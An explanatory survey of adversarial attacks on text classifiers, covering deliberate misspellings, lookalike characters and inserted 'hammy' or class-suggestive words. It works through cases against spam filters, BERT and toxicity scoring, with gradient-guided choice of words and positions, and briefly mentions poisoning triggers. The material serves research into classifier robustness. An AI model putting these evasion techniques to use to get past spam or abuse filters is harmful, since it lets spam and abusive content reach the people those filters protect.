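# Adversarial Manipulation of Text Classifiers by Inserted Words and Deliberate Misspellings

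## Text classifiers and the edits that fool them

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed list of categories. Mail providers classify messages as spam or legitimate, review sites sort comments into favourable and unfavourable, and news services file articles by subject. Developers train the programs that do this on texts whose labels they already know, using a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match most of those labels.

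Trained classifiers do well on ordinary text, but very small changes can make them give wrong labels. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a news item about the South African township of Soweto, which was marking its centenary "in a mood of optimism". A classifier labelled the item world news with 57% probability. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", it labelled the item science and technology with 95% probability. A human reader would not think the topic had changed. An adversarial edit is a small change to a text, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong label while a human reader's label stays the same. The edit can be a misspelling, as in this example, or an inserted word.

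### From text to label

A text classifier first has to convert text into numbers. Software splits the passage into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters, depending on the model. It then looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. Layers of arithmetic combine the embeddings into one score per class. Finally, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, hypothetical scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for four news subjects become 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability, so an attacker only has to make another class the most probable.

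*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) describes a word-level model that later attackers often targeted. The model represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. It slides filters along the sentence, 100 each for windows of three, four and five words, and keeps only the highest response from each filter. The final layer therefore receives 300 numbers, each computed from one short stretch of the sentence. Such a model depends on its word list. Of the 18,765 distinct words in one of Kim's collections of film reviews, 2,317 had no ready-made vector, so Kim gave them random starting values. A string missing from the list is an out-of-vocabulary word, and word-level models typically replace every such string with the same "unknown" symbol.

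Character-level models take characters as input, so they don't need a word list. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, fed their network up to 1,014 characters of each text, drawn from an alphabet of 70. They hoped it would learn misspellings naturally. The Soweto example came from a model that builds its word representations out of characters, so that hope does not hold for every model that uses characters.

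Subword models use units between words and characters. *BERT* (2018), the best known of these models, has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which splits into "scroll" and "ing". A misspelled word is rarely treated as "unknown", but it can split into different pieces from the correctly spelled word. BERT's developers trained it on large amounts of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on labelled examples of a particular task. To classify a text, the model places a special token in front of it and computes the class scores from that token's final vector.

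A large language model can classify text without a classification layer. The user writes an instruction and adds the passage, and the model generates a label as ordinary text. The output is therefore not always a clear label. *BadTemplate* (2026) counts an answer as correct if the expected label occurs anywhere in the output. *PivotAttack* (2026), whose targets include the language models Qwen and Gemma, excludes texts for which those models refused to answer.

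### The test collections

Much of the evidence in this field comes from a handful of public datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Titles and short descriptions of news articles | World, sports, business, science/technology | 120,000 for training, 7,600 for testing |
| DBpedia | Titles and abstracts of Wikipedia articles | 14, among them company, building, film and village | 560,000 for training, 70,000 for testing |
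| MR | One-sentence film reviews | Positive, negative | 10,662 |
| SST | Film-review sentences with newer labels | Five grades, or two (SST-2) | 11,855, or 9,613 without the neutral ones |
| IMDB | Film reviews, often many sentences long | Positive, negative | 25,000 for training, 25,000 for testing |

Zhang and colleagues built the AG News and DBpedia datasets, and Kim describes MR and SST. The IMDB figures come from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*. *PivotAttack* still uses MR and SST-2, and *BadTemplate* still uses samples of AG News and DBpedia.

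In the original experiments on the news and encyclopedia datasets, Zhang and colleagues compared their neural networks with a linear model that counts words and short phrases. The linear model misclassified 7.64% of the AG News test examples and 1.31% of those in DBpedia, fewer than any neural network in the comparison. A program can therefore do very well on these tests by adding up the evidence from particular words, using almost no information about how the sentence fits together. In theory, this kind of program is also the easiest to fool.

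### A worked example

An invented classifier for film reviews gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is evidence of a favorable review and negative if it is evidence against one. "Charming" has a weight of +1.6, "funny" +0.9 and "slow" −1.4. All other words in the original review have a weight of zero, and a constant, the bias, adds −0.3 to every review. The score *s* is the sum of the bias and the weights of the words in the review. The function 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), the two-class form of softmax, converts the score into the probability that the review is positive. This model is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use to teach text classification in *Speech and Language Processing*.

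| Review | Sum | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming and funny, if slow. | 1.6 + 0.9 − 1.4 − 0.3 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Charmimg and funny, if slow. | 0.9 − 1.4 − 0.3 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Charming and funny, if slow: just the thing for a boring Sunday. | 1.6 + 0.9 − 1.4 − 2.0 − 0.3 | −1.2 | 23% |

The misspelled review loses the 1.6 points for "charming" because "charmimg" is not on the word list. The longer review keeps every word of the original but adds "boring", which scores −2.0 even though it describes the Sunday, not the film. Any reader would still call all three reviews favourable.

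An attacker who may only misspell words can at most remove the evidence already in the text. Here, the lowest score misspelling can reach is −1.7, a probability of 15%, when both "charming" and "funny" are lost. If the review had contained no negative words and the bias had been zero, misspellings alone could not have pushed the score below zero. Insertion has no such floor because it adds evidence. How far it can lower the score depends on how many words the attacker may add and how negative the most negative word in the vocabulary is.

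In a neural model, a word's effect depends on its neighbours rather than adding a fixed weight to the score. An unknown symbol has its own embedding, which may push the score in either direction. The distinction between lost and added evidence is still useful for a first guess about what an edit has done.

### What counts as an adversarial edit

Let *x* be the original text, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier. An altered text *x′* is an adversarial edit of *x* when four things hold:

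- *f*(*x*) = *y*: the classifier was right to begin with.
- *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*: it is wrong afterwards.
- *x′* belongs to a set of permitted edits of *x*, for instance all texts that differ from *x* in one word.
- A competent reader would still give *x′* the label *y*.

An edit that meets the last condition is label-preserving. Surveys use similar definitions. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) requires that *F*(*x*) = *y*, that *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, and that the size of the change be below a threshold. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes label preservation in its notation by giving the edited text the same true label as the original.

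The permitted set of edits must be defined more carefully for text than for images, where the study of adversarial examples in neural networks began. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but two different texts are never quite indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They define an attack by a goal and a list of constraints that the edited text must satisfy, and they let the constraints vary with the situation. Someone trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, whereas someone sharing an illegal copy of a document does not mind if readers notice the changes. HotFlip's character attack, for example, may change at most 10% of the characters, and only where the result is not a word in the vocabulary.

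The condition about the reader is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to check, because no program can check it directly. Ebrahimi and colleagues remark that a classifier is right to change its answer when "this was a good movie" becomes "this was a bad movie." Researchers disagree about whether published attacks leave the human label unchanged.

Random typos, synonym substitution and paraphrase resemble adversarial misspelling and insertion. Random typos differ from adversarial misspellings because nobody has selected them for their effect, and in the HotFlip experiments random character changes fooled the classifier less often than changes chosen with knowledge of the model. Synonym substitution replaces a word with one of similar meaning. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier based on BERT rates "Perfect performance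 by the actor" 99% positive and "Spotless performance by the actor" 100% negative. Paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence. Synonym substitution and paraphrase can both satisfy the four conditions, and many experiments on defences use synonym attacks, but misspelling and insertion raise separate questions about unknown strings and evidence in the wrong place.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples, from evasion, in which the classifier is already fixed and the attacker can change only the input. Adversarial edits are a form of evasion. A trigger word that someone plants during training may look just like an inserted word, but it works because the training data was tampered with.

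### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the model's error changes as each input number changes, and the attacker can use it to estimate which edit would do the most harm. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output. Some services return a probability for each class, so the attacker can see when a failed edit moves the text closer to the boundary between classes. Others return only the label, so most failed edits look alike. *PivotAttack* works with only the label. An attacker who can neither read the model nor query it may train a substitute model, find edits that fool it, and hope they also fool the target.

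Xu and colleagues consider black-box attacks the more practical threat, since companies usually keep their models' parameters private. White-box attacks are still worth running on one's own model, because a failed black-box attack may only show that the search was poor. Full knowledge of the model allows a better estimate of the worst case.

An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker needs a particular wrong label. A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one when there are fourteen classes, but with two classes there is only one wrong label, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

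### Two ways of keeping score

Two figures recur throughout the literature. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct classifications that the attacker manages to change. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attacker has tried the permitted edits. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) spells out the difference in what each one counts: texts that the classifier got wrong from the start drop out of the success rate but still weigh on the accuracy. If the attacker tries every correctly classified text, it follows that

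accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Results in *TextAttack*, a software library for running published attacks under common conditions, show why it is useful to look at both. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence word by word, on 3,000 examples from SST-2. It classified 77.30% of the test sentences correctly. TextFooler, a synonym attack, reduced its accuracy to 2.23%, which is a success rate of 97% by the formula. A misspelling attack by Pruthi and colleagues was much less effective, reducing accuracy to 59.01%, a success rate of 24%.

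They also trained a version of the network on texts that TextFooler had altered. Under the misspelling attack, this version's accuracy was 52.60%, lower than before the extra training, even though the attack's success rate works out at only 15%. The extra training had cut the network's ordinary accuracy to 61.85%, so it started with fewer correct answers. Anyone who reported only the success rate would have called the network more robust to misspellings, although it gave users fewer correct labels.

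Neither figure means much without the conditions of the test. In one comparison in *PivotAttack*, with at most 100 queries per text, the attack succeeded on 51.5% of MR reviews, altering 6.0% of the tokens, and on 12.9% of Yelp reviews, altering 1.6%. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) therefore reports the number of queries, the share of tokens changed and an automatic measure of similarity in meaning along with what it calls post-attack accuracy.

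In work on planted triggers, "attack success rate" usually has a different meaning. *BadTemplate*, for example, uses it for the share of texts containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

### From spam filters to neural networks

People were making such edits for money well before anyone tried them on neural networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers learned to get past filters by inserting "non-spam" words into their messages and breaking up "spam" words with stray punctuation. These are the same two kinds of edit as in the film review, and the filters had the same form too. A naive Bayes filter, the common type at the time, gives each word a weight based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and compares the sum with a threshold.

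Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest as a game in which every change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer. A spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product. This limit is an early, commercial version of the rule that people must still give the edited text its original label.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words had to be added to each message for half of the blocked spam to get through. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression, both trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, because so many spammers were already padding their messages with random words. Words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. With a well-chosen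 source of such words, 150 or fewer were enough against either filter, and a spammer who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed only 30. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) also distinguishes random words from "hammy" ones, which are more likely to appear in wanted mail than in spam.

At the same rate of wrongly blocked mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so it was the better filter by the usual standard. But it also put far more weight on single features, which made it a more tempting target for attackers. The feature it most strongly associated with legitimate mail supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

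From 2017 onwards, researchers ran many more experiments on neural classifiers, and they tried to change only a few words or characters rather than add 150 words. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2018) tested attacks on the character-level network of Zhang and colleagues and the word-level network of Kim. A method borrowed from work on images changed the label of a passage about a Suzuki motorcycle, but it inserted so many stray letters that the text became unreadable. Choosing a few important words worked better. Inserting the single word "historic" changed the classification of a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange from 99.7% "company" to 88.6% "building".

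Researchers then published attacks faster than defences. Of the 47 papers on adversarial text that Wang and colleagues had collected by late 2019, 43 were about attacks, three dealt with testing and verification, and one specialised in defence.

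## Deliberate misspellings

The smallest adversarial edits change a single character. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, note that linguists distinguish errors, which come from not knowing the right form, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness, and that neither term covers deliberate misspellings. An attacker's misspelling can look exactly like a typist's, but the attacker chose it from many possible misspellings because it changed the classifier's label.

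### Ways to change a character

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) studied four kinds of edit: swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, adding a letter, and replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Other attacks replace characters with ones that look similar.

| Edit | What happens | "beautiful" becomes |
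|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two adjacent letters change places | beuatiful |
| Drop | One letter disappears | beautful |
| Add | A new letter appears | beautxiful |
| Neighbouring key | The letter on an adjacent key replaces the right one | beautigul |
| Lookalike | A symbol of similar shape replaces a letter | beaut1ful |

Pruthi and colleagues never change the first or last letter of a word, and they don't edit stopwords (very common words such as "the") or words of fewer than four letters. The rule comes from psychological research on reading, which found that people can understand words with jumbled insides as long as the outer letters stay in place. It is meant to ensure that the edits preserve each review's label, and it seems to have worked fairly well. In a small check, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

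Another way to limit the attacker is to cap the number of edits. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, so "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Hallo" and 2 from "Haloo". Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, call a classifier *k*-robust at a text if every string within distance *k* of it gets the same label. A swap usually counts as two edits, and each of the other changes in the table counts as one. Their attacker may also insert or delete spaces, which Pruthi and colleagues do not allow.

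Lookalike characters work because software identifies characters by code number and people identify them by shape. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2021), in *Unicode Evil*, report that changing "bad" to "bâd" was enough to change the output of Google's language service from negative to positive.

### One misspelled word in three kinds of model

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) takes the phrase "should inspire reaction in its audience" from a film review in the SST collection and changes "inspire" to "inspird", imitating a slip to an adjacent key. The effect depends on the units of text the classifier works with.

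A word-level model treats "inspird" as an unknown word because the string is not on its word list. The model therefore loses any evidence that "inspire" supplied, even though six of the letters are correct. Occasionally a misspelling is itself on the list, as when "dumb" loses a letter and becomes "dub", and the model then uses the embedding of the wrong word.

A subword model splits a string that is not in its vocabulary into smaller pieces. As *Noisy Text Data* (2020) explains, BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what is left. "Communicates" becomes "communicate" and "##s", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. This works well for regular endings but badly for typos. "Inspird" becomes "ins", "##pi" and "##rd". These pieces have little to do with inspiration, and BERT learned their embeddings from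 other words that contain them. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) gives another example, in which "boston" stays whole but "bosfon" becomes "bo", "##sf" and "##on".

Different misspellings of the same word can split into different tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of large language models, gives the example of "development", which is a single token. "Develpoment" splits into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment", while "develfopment" splits into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". Recent tokenizers still split misspelled words this way. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg".

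When a character-level model receives "inspird", six of the seven letters are the same as in "inspire". In the version that Pruthi and colleagues tested, a small network processes the letters of each word in both directions and produces one vector for the word. Ideally, the vector for "inspird" would lie close to the vector for "inspire", but the design does not guarantee this.

Based on this description, the word-level model should be the most fragile of the three, because it discards the whole misspelled word while the others keep part of it.

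### What one or two edits do to accuracy

Pruthi and colleagues tested that expectation on the two-class version of SST. They trained three LSTM networks, one on words, one on characters and one on both, and fine-tuned BERT on the same task. For each sentence, they tried each permitted edit in turn until one changed the label. For attacks with two edits, they kept the single edit that most reduced the model's confidence, then tried every edit to the remaining words. Searching all pairs of edits might have found more failures, so the reported accuracies under two edits may be too high.

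The success rates in this table follow from the accuracies by the formula given earlier.

| Model | Accuracy, no edit | One edit | Two edits | Success rate, one edit | Success rate, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% | 49% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% | 56% |
| Character-level | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% | 80% |
| BERT (subword) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% | 73% |

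One well-chosen letter edit reverses about 49% of the answers that BERT had right (1 − 45.8/90.3). Its accuracy falls to 45.8%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing on this task. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker keeps trying edits until the answer is wrong.

The expectation about fragments was wrong. BERT is 11 points more accurate than the word-level network without an attacker, but 13 points less accurate after one edit. It also loses the most accuracy of the four models. The character-level network loses less but started lower, so it ends with the lowest accuracy and the highest attack success rate.

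### Why fragments gave the attacker more to work with

The explanation Pruthi and colleagues offer is that a model which distinguishes more strings gives an attacker more strings to try. The word "beautiful" has nine letters, seven of them internal. An attacker who follows their rules can make

- 6 swaps, one for each adjacent pair of internal letters;
- 7 drops, one for each internal letter;
- up to 208 additions, because there are 8 gaps between the first letter and the last, and 26 letters that could go into each.

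A few of the additions produce the same string. For example, putting a second "t" before the "t" gives the same result as putting it after. Removing these duplicates leaves 201 strings. Neighbouring keys add roughly 30 more, depending on which keys count as neighbours.

A word-level model treats nearly all misspelled words as the same input, "unknown". One review that Pruthi and colleagues use as an example reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Five of its words are long enough to edit, which allows 27 swaps, 32 drops and 962 additions. Against the word-level network, almost all of these edits just turn one of the five words into "unknown", so the attacker has only about five different inputs to try. Against BERT or the character-level network, the attacker has about a thousand, and only one has to work. Pruthi and colleagues call this freedom a model's sensitivity,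 and they propose a spelling-correction defence that tries to reduce it.

If this is right, the kinds of edit with the most options should lower accuracy the most, and the kinds should differ little in their effect on the word-level model. Both predictions hold in the table, which gives accuracy after one edit of each kind.

| Edit | Options in "beautiful" | Word-level | BERT | Character-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
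| Swap | 6 | 64.3% | 64.1% | 53.6% |
| Drop | 7 | 63.7% | 59.2% | 48.8% |
| Neighbouring key | about 30 | 60.2% | 54.3% | 40.8% |
| Add | up to 208 | 60.0% | 46.2% | 33.8% |

Going from swaps to additions costs the word-level network 4 points, BERT 18 and the character-level network 20.

An extra letter does not seem to be inherently more harmful than a swap. Sun and colleagues also attacked BERT on SST, but with typos that a hurried typist might make on a real keyboard, and insertions did the least damage. Their explanation is that a slip such as "applee" may hardly change how the tokenizer splits the word. "Robustnesss", for example, keeps "robust" and "##ness" and only gains an "##s". Insertions seem to be dangerous when the attacker can choose any letter and any place inside the word, and fairly mild otherwise.

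*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), which introduced the DeepWordBug attack, found that a word-level LSTM lost 68% of its accuracy on average and a character-level network 48%. This appears to contradict the earlier result, in which the character-level model was more vulnerable. The two architectures differed in more than their input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input type, but the search method probably matters too. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it, DeepWordBug picks out the important words and then puts a random typo into each, so it doesn't benefit from having hundreds of possible typos to choose from. Against a word-level model, however, almost any typo makes the word unrecognizable.

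Sun and colleagues report a smaller result that supports the same conclusion. They tested the typos they had chosen to fool BERT on two other networks, one using only word embeddings and one that also used short character sequences. One typo lowered the first network's accuracy from 85.4% to 79.0% and the second's from 85.7% to 79.8%. Character information therefore did no harm, and perhaps helped slightly, when the typos were chosen to fool a different model. A gap of less than a point is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the view that character sequences help against typos in general and hurt against an attacker who searches for the most damaging one.

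The choice of word made a much larger difference in the same experiments. BERT scored 92.9% on the unedited sentences. Its score fell to 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word, and to 69.0% when the typo was in the word with the largest gradient. A typo in the word with the smallest gradient lowered the score by only about one point.

People were less likely to notice typos in the words that mattered most to BERT. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos in 100 sentences. With five typos in each sentence, they noticed something wrong in about 19 sentences when the typos were in those words, and in about 41 when the typos were in the words that mattered least. This is probably because the unimportant words are often very common. The typo in "Ut's a charming and often affecting journey" looks odd at once, but it doesn't change BERT's answer.

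### Longer texts

SST reviews are single sentences, so one word can provide much of the evidence for a review's sentiment. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) allowed up to ten misspelled words per text but only four attempts at each word. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 91.4% to 42.2%, close to what Pruthi and colleagues achieved with one edit and an exhaustive search. Under the same limits, its accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews fell from 88.0% to 60.6%.

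An attacker with no fixed limit on edits can change more of a classifier's answers. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the method of Pruthi and colleagues on AG News until it succeeded or ran out of options, it changed 90.0% of BERT's correct answers, with an average of 6.3 edits. Their own attack, Charmer, changed 98.5% with an average of 3.7. Longer texts also have more possible edits. A text of *n* characters has 2*n* + 1 places for an edit, counting the characters and the gaps around them. The longest AG News items have 844 characters, so even an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows up to about 47,000 single edits.

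### From "film" to "flim"

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, a character-level network classifies a description of the comedy *Maisie* as "film" with 99.6% confidence. When "comedy film property" is changed to "comedy flim property", the network classifies the description as "company" with 99.0% confidence, even though it still contains "films" further on and "(film)" at the end. The attackers found "flim" in a collection of common spelling mistakes.

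The network represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that character. Swapping "i" and "l" therefore changes four numbers, two in the second position of the word and two in the third. For each number, the paper gives two gradients, one for the error measured against the label "film" and one for the error measured against "company". The attacker wants the "film" error to rise and the "company" error to fall.

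| Position in the word | Number that changes | Gradient of the "film" error | Gradient of the "company" error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | "i" entry, from 1 to 0 | −0.019 | +4.615 |
| Second | "l" entry, from 0 to 1 | +0.007 | −1.717 |
| Third | "i" entry, from 0 to 1 | +0.015 | −3.505 |
| Third | "l" entry, from 1 to 0 | −0.032 | +7.622 |

A positive gradient means that the error rises when the number rises. In the first row the number falls, so the "film" error, which has a negative gradient, rises, and the "company" error, which has a positive gradient, falls. The changes in the other three rows also help the attacker. Multiplying each gradient by its change of +1 or −1 and adding the results for each error gives a predicted rise of 0.07 in the "film" error and a predicted fall of 17.5 in the "company" error.

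These sums correctly predict the direction of each change in the error, but not its size. If the error is the negative logarithm of the probability, as is usual for classifiers, the "film" error actually rose from 0.004 to at least 4.6. The estimates are far off because gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and replacing a letter changes a number from 0 to 1.

This example is the only one of the paper's 26 edited texts in which a misspelling was enough by itself to change the classification. In 24 of the others, the attackers inserted at least one phrase.

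### What people write

People who misspell words to get past a filter do so without computing gradients. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) observes that some internet users alter their spelling when they write about controversial subjects such as politics and vaccine mandates, or when they abuse others. For *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues collected more than 600,000 such spellings from over 18 million sentences. To find them, they extended Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames by sound, in which "Smith" and "Smyth" share the code S530. Their program, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike and keeps those that also differ by only a few character edits.

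The spellings it found follow no fixed set of rules. Writers repeat letters ("diiirty"), insert hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), spell by sound ("republikan") and use capitals to highlight a word inside another ("democRATs"). Most of these spellings keep the sound of the word, while randomly swapping or replacing letters often changes it.

Le and colleagues then checked how many machine-made spellings people use. They generated every variant that each attack could make of five offensive words and counted those that at least 50 different Reddit commenters had written. They repeated this with more than 3,000 offensive words and 34 million comments on news sites, this time counting every variant that appeared at least once.

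| Source of the spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (imitates typing errors) | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER (adds accents) | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO (collected from people) | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO's spellings came from online writing, so its high figures are expected. The low figures for the others are more informative, although the Reddit columns for VIPER and DeepWordBug are based on only 31 spellings each.

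Misspellings written by people also worked against classifiers. On three collections of abusive comments, ANTHRO changed 71% to 82% of BERT's correct answers, compared with 76% to 94% for TextBugger. Against RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, ANTHRO did better than TextBugger on all three. The version of BERT tested converts text to lower case, so it treats "democRATs" and "democrats" as the same word, whereas RoBERTa keeps the capitals. Such preprocessing can determine whether an attack works. VIPER succeeded at least 99% of the time against RoBERTa but at most 13% of the time against BERT, which strips accents before processing the text.

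Crowd workers who compared the two leading attacks thought ANTHRO's texts preserved the original meaning better, with an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 would mean no preference. They also thought its texts were more likely to have been written by a person. They considered "stuupid" a plausible typo, but not "sutpid".

Readers do not accept every misspelling that people write, however. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) put human-written misspellings into comments and asked crowd workers to judge the sentences. The workers approved 78% of the sentences overall and 89% of those with meaningful capitals, but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters ("stupd") or substituted symbols ("5tupid"). Those two types remove letters that readers need to recognise the word.

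Ye and colleagues also retested some older machine-made examples on Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. Earlier researchers had lowered one comment's score from 0.84 to 0.20 by writing "idiiot", and another's from 0.80 to 0.13 by writing "mo.ron". In 2022 the same two misspelled comments scored 0.88 and 0.86.

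## Inserted words that suggest another class

Attackers can also fool a classifier by keeping all the original words and adding new ones that suggest a different class, as "boring" did in the invented film review.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) defines insertion separately from substitution, reordering and deletion. If an attacker inserts *m* words into a text of *n* words, the new text has *n* + *m* words, and deleting the inserted words restores the original. However, many neural classifiers accept a fixed number of tokens and drop the rest. If a text already reaches that limit, each inserted word pushes another off the end, so an insertion can also remove evidence.

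Inserting a word can change a text's meaning even if every original word stays, as when "not" is put in front of "good". The attacker therefore needs a word that strongly raises the model's score for the wrong class but changes the meaning little for a reader.

### Finding the word and the place

*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, the paper with the "historic" and "flim" examples, describes a method for both choices. For each text used to train the character-level network, the attackers computed the gradient of the error for every character and kept the 50 characters with the largest gradients. They called a word "hot" if it contained at least three of these characters, and joined adjacent hot words into phrases. They then counted how often each phrase occurred in the texts of each class.

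For the class Building, the most frequent phrases were "historic" (7,279 times), "building" (4,954), "church" (3,978), "Register" (3,418) and "located" (2,604). Even "is a" was in the top ten. "Historic" and "Register" probably rank so high because many Wikipedia articles about buildings mention the US National Register of Historic Places. "Historic" is especially useful to an attacker because it can describe almost anything, while "church" would be much harder to fit into a description of a company.

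To choose where to insert a word, the attackers ran the same gradient computation on the text they wanted to alter and looked for the phrase that contributed most to its current label. In the description of the Uganda Securities Exchange, that phrase began with "principal stock exchange". Inserting "historic" directly before it changed the classification from 99.7% Company to 88.6% Building.

With softmax, the difference between two classes' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so we can estimate that one word's effect. Before the edit, Building had a probability of at most 0.3%, so its score was at least 5.8 below Company's. After the edit, Company had a probability of at most 11.4%, so Building's score was at least 2.0 above Company's. "Historic" therefore changed the difference between the two scores by at least 7.8. In the invented film-review classifier,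 "boring" changed it by only 2.0.

The exchange dates from 1997, so "historic" is a doubtful description, but no reader would conclude that the text is about a building.

The attackers used the same approach on Kim's word-level network, with gradients for whole words instead of characters. One review in the MR collection says that *Spider-Man* is better than any blockbuster "we had to endure last summer". Changing this to "last boring summer" moved the network's prediction from 97.8% positive to 90.2% negative, a shift of about 6.0 in log-odds. "Boring" describes the summer, so if anything it makes the film look better by comparison.

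### Hiding several words in a fact

Inserting one word is often not enough to change the classifier's output, and inserting several unconnected words would make the text read badly. The attackers therefore put the words in a clause or sentence that a reader could skip. They took the idea from text watermarking, in which an owner marks a document with small edits, such as adding phrases that carry no information.

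| Original text | What the attackers added | Typical words it contains | Change in the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a South Korean pop record | A true remark about the record label, "an entertainment company founded in 1996" | "company", "founded", "entertainment" | 99.9% Album to 94.0% Company |
| Description of a French light aircraft | An invented sentence about its appearance in a Cameron Crowe film | "romantic", "movie", "directed by", "American" | 99.9% Means of Transportation to 90.2% Film |
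| Unfavourable review of a music player | A clause about casual listeners "who might think the design is awesome and amazing" | "awesome", "amazing" | 99.7% negative to 87.3% positive |

They found the true remark by searching the web for the company's name together with words typical of the target class. If they found no suitable fact, they invented one, discarding any that a web search could disprove. A false sentence about Cameron Crowe doesn't change the subject of the article, so the edit counts as label-preserving. It does make the article less accurate, which would matter to an encyclopedia but not much to a spammer. The clause in the third example attributes the praise to other people, so the reviewer's own opinion stays the same.

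For some texts, no single edit was enough to change the label. The network gave a description of three old roads in Boston an 83.7% probability of being about a building. Removing a phrase lowered that figure by 27.3 points, inserting an invented sentence about exhibitions of navy aircraft lowered it by 17.5, and writing "Cast1e" for "Castle" lowered it by 10.1. These reductions add up to about 55 points, which would leave Building at 29%. But when the attackers made all three edits together, the network labelled the text Means of Transportation with 95.7% probability, which left Building with at most 4.3%.

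### Twenty-six attacks, made by hand

The main test in the paper consists of 26 attacks on the DBpedia network. In 13 of them, the attackers moved one description of a vehicle into each of the other 13 classes. In the rest, they moved one text from each of those classes into some other class. On average, an attack needed 2.5 inserted phrases, 1.0 modifications and 0.6 removals. The network's average confidence was 98.1% in the correct label before the edits and 84.7% in the wrong label afterwards.

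The vehicle text needed 3.5 insertions on average, and the other texts needed 1.5. This is probably because the attackers had to move the vehicle text into every other class, whereas they could choose a similar class as the target for each of the other texts. Six of the 26 attacks used only insertions, and two of those needed just a single phrase.

These results show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would work. The 26 attacks used only 14 different texts. A person took about 15 minutes to compose each edited text, after 116 hours of computing to collect the typical phrases for all 14 classes. The attackers also needed the training texts and the classifier's confidence scores, even when they did not use gradients.

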